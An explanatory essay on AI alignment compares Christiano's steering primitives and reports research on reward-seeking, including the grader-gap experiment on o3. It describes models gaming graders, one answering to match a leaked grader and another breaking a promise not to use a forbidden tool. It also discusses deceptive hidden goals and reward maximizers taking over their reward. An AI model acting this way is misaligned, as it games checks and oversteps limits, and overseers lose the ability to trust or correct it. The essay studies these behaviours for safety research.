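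On one reading, training leaves a model with habits that earned reward. For example, a model might always mark difficult tests to be skipped without representing that it is being graded. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

On the other reading, the model works out what its grader rewards and does that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from late in a model's training. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt revealed a "grader" that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

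Developers should respond differently to a bad habit than to a reward-seeker. They can find a bad habit by testing for it, and train it away. A reward-seeker behaves well wherever it expects good behaviour to score well, which includes most safety tests, so a low cheating rate is weaker evidence of what it will do when nobody is grading. Punishing it for a cheat may only correct its beliefs about what the grader rewards. But Christiano's plan to expose cheats by offering harmless chances to cheat should work better on a reward-seeker, which has a reason to take every chance it thinks will be rewarded.

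Most of the evidence so far fits both readings. Vaid's agents cheated more when they learned what would be accepted, as reward-seekers would. But they may have taken the sentence as permission, and some wrote that the approach seemed acceptable based on past records. The chess models may simply have taken the order to win too literally.

To tell reward-seeking from habit, researchers need to change what a model believes about its grader and keep everything else the same. Reward-seeking behaviour should change with the belief, while a habit should stay the same. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested this with two copies of the same model. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks implying that graders reward a certain coding style, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained the other on documents implying the reverse. Because the graders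 and the leadership always disagree, the model can't please the grader by doing what it thinks its developer wants.

They measured

grader gap = rate when the grader wants the style − rate when the developer wants it.

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A fixed habit would give a gap of zero, and a model that acted as its developer wanted would have a negative gap.

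Across successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed close to zero. The effect extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had far more influence on whether it kept its promise in a late version than in an early one.

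One check on the method used models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack rewards. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 33 points before this training and 86 after. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, and Redwood had also judged that it had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

This is the best evidence yet that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour follow its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because the grader gap would look the same if the model were pleasing the grader to protect some other goal from being trained away. The model could also be acting partly out of habit. The o3 results come from a single run, and safety training might have changed them.

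Two further tests would help distinguish habit from a desire for reward. Researchers could check whether a model invents kinds of cheating that its training never rewarded, which habit wouldn't explain. They could also convince the model that grading has stopped for good. A habit should continue, but a model that wants only reward would no longer have a reason to behave as the grader liked.

Someone with only black-box access can't run the grader-gap test, because it requires training the model further. They can put claims about the grader in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues warn that models may not believe these claims. Højmark and colleagues recommend that developers look for reward-seeking during training, so the buyer of a finished assistant would have to ask its developer for the results.

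## How do the four primitives rank, and why do researchers disagree?

Reward training has caused developers considerable trouble, which fits Christiano's 2015 ranking of the primitives. In Arbital's review of the steering problem, he thought he had a reasonable candidate solution for a box that answers any precisely posed question as well as a human. His solution for a very powerful predictor was "promising but unsatisfying". His solution for a reward maximizer, or a supervised learner trained on labelled examples, was only "superficially plausible", and he had little idea whether it would work.

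He had different reasons for each verdict. The answerer's solution is hard to test and hard to adapt to realistic boxes, which answer some questions well and others badly. The predictor's solution needs a very powerful predictor, but builders can test it thoroughly and train the predictor directly on the predictions that matter, instead of hoping that skill on easy questions carries over to hard ones. The solution for reward maximizers has no comparable advantage, but would be the most valuable to get right because it would imply a solution under almost any other reasonable assumptions.

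All three solutions need some luck. Christiano assumed that the learners make very few errors or make most of them early, or else that no small set of decisions is critical. He worried that many AIs might fail at the same moment, and that a reward maximizer might decide at a key moment that it cared about something other than reward. He compared this to humans, who often choose to do things other than reproduce even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

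His ranking therefore compares how hard the boxes are to use if they work as specified, and leaves out the difficulty of getting a box that does.

### Five measures of difficulty

The table compares the primitives on five measures. The formal answerer has two rows because its two versions differ so much.

| Primitive | What the contract promises | Can builders test the assistant? | What people can oversee | Performance lost | Main danger |
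|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language answerer | Good answers even where nobody can check | Only on questions with known answers | Predicted ratings, and the arguments for them | Good actions that the imagined user wouldn't appreciate | It reports what people would believe |
| Formal answerer (probabilities) | Good estimates of computations nobody can run | Hardly at all | Very little | None in theory | It serves a wrong definition of what the user wants |
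| Formal answerer (proofs) | Nothing, since a checker tests each proof | Proofs yes, the meaning of the statement no | The statement to prove | Everything that nobody can state formally | It proves the wrong thing |
| Predictor | Accurate probabilities on data like its training data | Yes, on data the builders hold back | Probabilities, and pairs of similar cases | Little up to human level, much above it | It predicts a harmful author |
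| Reward maximizer | Nearly as much reward as a human would earn | The score yes, whether it deserves the score often no | Ratings of actions or results | Little | It games or takes over the reward |

The contract column gives roughly the same order as Christiano's ranking, except for the box that returns proofs, because a box with a stronger guarantee leaves less for the builder to add. But the answerer's guarantee covers questions nobody can check, which makes it the hardest to obtain, so the answerer ranks first only if someone else has already secured that guarantee.

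The ranking differs in the other columns. The box that returns proofs is the easiest to check but the least useful as a general assistant. The reward maximizer loses little performance but has the worst failures.

### Turning one box into another

Christiano's claim that a solution for reward maximizers would cover the other boxes relies on converting one box into another. If builders can easily turn box A into box B, any method that works for B also works for A.

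Suppose builders know how to make a safe assistant from a reward maximizer but have only an answerer. They can ask it which action would earn the most reward, take that action and tell it the result. This loop is a reward maximizer, so their method can use it. With a predictor, they can use what Hubinger and colleagues call a decision transformer, a model that predicts an episode's reward before its actions. The builders fill in a high reward and let the model predict the actions. This gives them unusual control, since they can ask for a good result instead of the best possible one. But they can also ask for a reward far above any in the training data, which Hubinger and colleagues consider more dangerous than ordinary reward training.

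Arbital's definition of a reward maximizer covers a program that tries many strategies and keeps the one with the highest score, so it is hard to imagine a powerful AI that nobody could use this way. A box that only returns proofs is a partial exception, because somebody would first have to describe the conference mathematically.

Conversions in the other direction are less reliable. Builders can turn a reward maximizer into a predictor by rewarding it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, because it then earns the most on average by giving accurate probabilities. They can turn it into a prover by giving it a reward of 1 whenever a checker accepts its proof. But to turn it into a general answerer, they must be able to score its answers, and they face the generalization gap on questions where they can't. A predictor has the same limit, because it can predict what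 an expert would write about a disputed proof, but the expert may be wrong.

So an answerer can stand in for every other box, and no known conversion reliably produces an answerer. This is a good reason to treat the reward maximizer as the hardest box to steer, but it is a poor guide for builders who have an easier box, because conversion can destroy what made that box easy to steer. A predictor built only to be accurate does not pursue a high reward. Once its owner asks it for text that goes with a high reward, though, it may produce the same manipulative email that a reward maximizer would have found.

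Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discusses a more attractive conversion, from reward maximizer to answerer. Builders train the two side by side, and the answerer learns to tell a person whatever that person needs to predict and reproduce the reward maximizer's behaviour. The builders then discard the reward maximizer and keep the answerer. If this works, the answerer has the skills gained from reward training, and people can question it. However, the reward maximizer could do harm before the builders discard it, for instance by choosing actions that influence what the answerer learns.

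### Why rewards teach more slowly than corrections

Learning theory gives another reason to rank the reward maximizer last. A learner that receives only a reward finds out how well it did, but not what it should have done, which a correction would show.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible strategies for a year of conference emails, and exactly one is always right. If somebody shows the learner the correct email after each case, it can cross off every strategy that would have sent a different one. The learner always follows a strategy picked at random from those that remain. Any case likely to cause a mistake also eliminates many strategies, so the expected number of mistakes is at most the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 7.

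If the learner instead gets only a reward at the end of the year, 1 for the right strategy and 0 for any other, each failure rules out only one strategy. The learner will fail about 500 times on average and 999 times at worst. With a million strategies, the prediction learner would make at most about 14 mistakes on average, while the reward learner would fail about 500,000 times. In the worst case, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies for prediction, but in proportion to that number for reward learning.

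Real rewards are also noisy. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, discuss how many episodes a learner needs to find a strategy within ε of the best one. In the worst case, the number is at least on the order of

N / ε²,

where N is the smallest of three numbers: the possible strategies, the possible sequences of actions, and the pairs of a situation and an action. Trying every strategy about 1/ε² times and keeping the best does almost as well as anything else. With 1,000 strategies and ε = 0.1, that takes roughly 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Learning from correct labels would take roughly 700.

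Many sets of strategies are much easier than this. Jia and colleagues give an example that amounts to "follow the default, except in one particular situation". With 30 yes-or-no decisions in an episode and a very large number of possible situations, the formula gives about a billion episodes, but they prove that on the order of 30³, or 27,000, are enough. Each strategy departs from the default at most once per episode, so a small set of experiments can test all of them.

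Episode length also matters. If a learner makes one yes-or-no decision and gets its reward immediately, it can tell from the reward which choice was right, and most of the gap disappears. This is an advantage of schemes that break work into small steps and rate each one, apart from their effects on safety.

In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) traces the difficulty to two causes. A reward learner has to explore, because it finds out about an action only by trying it. It also has to allow for its own later mistakes when it decides what to do now. Li considers the theory of supervised learning more or less complete, but reward learning still has no equally complete theory. Some problems are manageable if the learner can reset a simulator to any earlier situation, which is impossible with a real conference, but take far too many episodes if it must start from the beginning each time.

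These results measure how much training a box needs before it satisfies its contract. They don't measure how bad each failure is, or how the box will behave on questions without feedback.

Imitators can also have a guarantee that suits safety better than one about average performance. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask a human demonstrator what to do. It shows that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge can be bounded. The imitator's requests for help quickly become rarer. A low-regret contract for a reward maximizer gives no such protection, because the highest-scoring action may be one that no human would take.

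### What other researchers compare

Christiano assumed that each box keeps its contract. Hubinger's review also considers whether training will produce such a box. It judges each of the 11 proposals on four points:

- whether people would like a system that really pursued the training objective (outer alignment)
- whether training would produce a system that pursues it (inner alignment)
- whether a leading team could afford the training without losing its lead
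- whether the result would be useful enough to replace less safe AI.

Hubinger gives no overall ranking, but some of the comparisons imply one. Iterated amplification trained perfectly by imitation would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting each other. If it were trained on approval instead, the tree would also contain models at every level, each optimizing for the approval of a person helped by an older model further down. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe, because the training directly rewards a model for fooling its overseer. Reward modelling has a similar problem.

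The order may reverse if the primitives are ranked by usefulness. A model trained on approval can offer ideas that no person would have had, and one trained on a learned reward can also pick up long-term strategies. Hubinger warns that ideas that only sound good could cancel this advantage, and that people might not notice for a long time.

The review also covers two deliberately restricted systems. Microscope AI is a predictor that never acts. People use tools to look inside it and learn what it has discovered about the data, then make the decisions themselves. STEM AI resembles a formal answerer. It works only on science, engineering and mathematics, and its builders try to keep it from thinking about people at all, which should make it worse at manipulation. Hubinger's main doubt is whether either would be useful enough. STEM AI might help cure major diseases, but it couldn't help align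 later AI systems, because that work involves thinking about people. It might even make dangerous AI easier to build.

By 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought that predictors posed the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of, and that careful conditioning was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a language model. They reasoned that training favours simple solutions, and that a model that already understands the world needs very little extra information to have the goal of predicting the next token. It needs much more to have the goal of satisfying human preferences, because it must also represent what those preferences are or where to find them.

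A model with a hidden goal avoids that problem because it can have any simple goal and work out during training what its overseers want to see. This gives deception an advantage over a complicated goal such as satisfying preferences, but little or none over prediction. Next-token training also scores each prediction immediately, so it doesn't directly reward long-term plans, and it puts less pressure on a model to learn about its own situation.

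The argument is plausible, but Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out a gap. A predictor must also learn how the world produces its data and how to extend that to new cases. "Do whatever gains the most power" might be a short way to encode a rule that looks right in training. They would want to look inside the model to be sure, which isn't possible with a black box.

Their preference also holds only up to roughly human level, since they accept that a predictor of humans can't match an agent above it. Even below that level, a model that divides up a problem as a person would may fail to use its own strengths. An assistant that only predicts humans will also tend to claim to be human, when it should tell users that it is an AI.

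Cohen and Hutter focus on the worst failure, human extinction. They consider the risk from imitators small and see a "stark contrast" with reward maximizers that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planners without stalling that effort by trying to heavily restrict safer algorithms too. This divides systems into two groups more than it ranks them. It also leaves unclear where to put an email assistant that gets a reward after every message, since it is a reward maximizer but may have no reason to plan beyond the next reply.

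Yudkowsky's arguments imply that the primitives differ much less in safety. If good prediction requires planning and choosing what to think about, a predictor or answerer strong enough to be useful contains much of what makes an agent dangerous. He also imagined a provability oracle that might be safe but would be useless. On this view, restricting a black box makes it safer mainly by making it less useful.

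Cohen and Hutter's replies weaken the claim that a planner inside a predictor would pursue its own goals. But a similar problem could arise without such a planner. A predictor might be excellent at planning but only fair at guessing what a person is trying to achieve. It would then write competent plans for slightly wrong goals, and short tests might not reveal this.

AI's recent progress in mathematics doesn't settle how useful a restricted box could be. The AI that proved a compression library correct was a general-purpose model, and nobody has shown that a box trained only on mathematics would have done as well.

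Much of the disagreement comes from researchers making different assumptions and asking different questions. Christiano assumes that a black box works as specified and looks for a way to build an aligned assistant from it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that training will produce a box that works as specified, so they prefer the one with the simplest goal. Cohen and Hutter consider only whether a box might kill everyone, while Yudkowsky wants to know whether it could save everyone. Someone could accept Christiano's ranking of boxes that work as specified and still agree with Hubinger and colleagues about which box to train.

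Yudkowsky also has a real disagreement with Cohen and Hutter about what to expect from a very capable predictor, and no experiment on today's models can easily show who is right.

### One model, several primitives

Developers in 2026 combine several boxes in one system. Suppose a conference chair asks a coding agent to repair the booking software. The agent's knowledge of code comes mostly from next-token prediction, and its manner comes partly from imitating demonstrations. Its persistence in getting tests to pass probably comes largely from reward training. The chair questions it in ordinary language, as if it were an answerer, and could ask for a proof in Lean that no room is ever double-booked.

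The mathematics of reward training shows how two of these primitives combine. Developers often reward a model for its score r and subtract λ times its divergence from the starting model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that this objective is the same whether the score comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. The model that maximizes it gives each reply a probability proportional to

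p₀(reply) × e^(r / λ),

where p₀ is the starting model's probability. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as keeping the original model but tilting it exponentially towards reward. An older paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

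Suppose the starting model would send late reviewers a polite reminder 99.9% of the time and a threat 0.1% of the time. A faulty reward model scores the reminder 1 and the threat 5.

| λ | Probability of the threat |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 99.99% |

As λ goes from large to small, the assistant changes from nearly a pure predictor to nearly a pure reward maximizer. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001. At the optimum for that value, a 0.01 advantage in score would multiply a reply's odds relative to another reply by about 22,000. The starting model still mattered in their experiments, largely because training stopped long before it reached that optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* also notes that practical training methods only approximate the formula.

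Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the model is still a predictor after reward training, which would merely condition it as a prompt would. But the starting model already has the machinery to predict people who make plans. Reward training might first select the prediction of a very helpful person, then remove everything except that person's ability to pursue a goal. Even if the model remains a predictor, the developer may not know what it is predicting, because "a very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same reward.

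During o3's training run, the model's behaviour increasingly followed its beliefs about its grader. This suggests that heavy reward training does more than select a pleasant character. But a model could also predict a character who cares about grades, so the result doesn't rule out the predictor view.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all current cutting-edge language models as reward-trained agents that are penalized for departing from a purely predictive base model. They show that this penalty does not reliably constrain advanced agents, partly because a good predictor gives some probability to very strange actions in situations unlike any in its data. In the example above, a model that always sent the threat would incur a penalty of only λ × ln 1,000, or about 6.9λ. An agent trained to maximize reward would still send it if the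 reward were large enough to outweigh that penalty.

This makes it hard to combine the best entries in the table. After reward training, the assistant no longer meets the predictor's contract, because its probabilities reflect the reward as well as the data. It doesn't meet the reward maximizer's contract either, because the penalty and early stopping limit how far it maximizes reward. It also lacks the safety that Cohen and Hutter claim for imitators.

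The mixture does need far fewer ratings to produce useful behaviour than a learner that starts from nothing. If prediction has already narrowed a million possible strategies to 20 sensible ones, reward training only has to distinguish between those 20.

The order of training may matter too. In a review, Hubinger considers combining imitation and reward, then gradually removing the reward so that training ends with imitation. Hubinger thinks this would usually be safer, because it is easier to understand what perfect imitation would lead to. Language models are usually trained in the opposite order, first on prediction, then on demonstrations, then on reward. A ranking of the primitives on their own can't show how dangerous the finished assistant is, but it is a reason to watch the last stage of training most closely.

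### Did prediction supply human concepts?

In 2015, many AI researchers also expected unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, to make the steering problem much easier. They hoped it would give machines the same concepts people use, so that users could state their wishes in ordinary language and be understood correctly.

In Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano advised safety researchers to assume that developers can train systems to do well at tasks with feedback, including prediction, but to assume little about how those systems represent the world. He argued that nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like, so existing methods, which amounted to good prediction, were probably the best available model of it. Researchers could also experiment on those methods straight away. Even if unsupervised learning came to dominate, he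 added, developers might still use feedback to turn what it had learned into useful behaviour.

Christiano meant this as research advice, not a forecast. He called the optimists' view "a very reasonable hypothesis" but wasn't persuaded that it was much more likely than not. Researchers at MIRI mostly thought that unsupervised learning definitely wouldn't solve these problems by default. Christiano's impression was that most of them also thought humanity was probably doomed if it had only the reward-based methods of the time.

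The optimists were right about a lot. Next-token prediction on ordinary text gave models a working grasp of words such as "polite", "fair" and "harm", and the first prompted assistants could apply them to situations their prompts didn't mention. Anyone who followed Christiano's advice strictly would have been slow to try methods that depend on this grasp, such as training a model on a written description of good character.

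Christiano's reasons have held up better than his caution about concepts. The form of unsupervised learning that succeeded was good prediction, and developers use demonstrations and rewards to make predictors useful. Reward training matters more now than it did for the first prompted assistants, so the work on reward maximizers was worthwhile.

One of Christiano's examples also remains unresolved. Suppose people train a system to recognize pictures that contain a human, and some of their labels are wrong. Christiano expected a more capable system to get better at predicting the labels. The optimists hoped it would learn which pictures really contain a human and correct the mistakes. A modern language model has probably learned both how people would label a picture and whether it contains a human, and the difficulty is getting it to answer with the latter. Canavan and colleagues saw a similar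 failure when models judged politicians' statements by political leaning instead of truth.

This narrows the gap between the first two boxes in Christiano's order. In 2015, a predictor gave builders neither the answerer's grasp of ordinary language nor its reliability on questions nobody can check. Today's predictors supply much of that grasp of language, but builders still have no dependable way to get the reliability.
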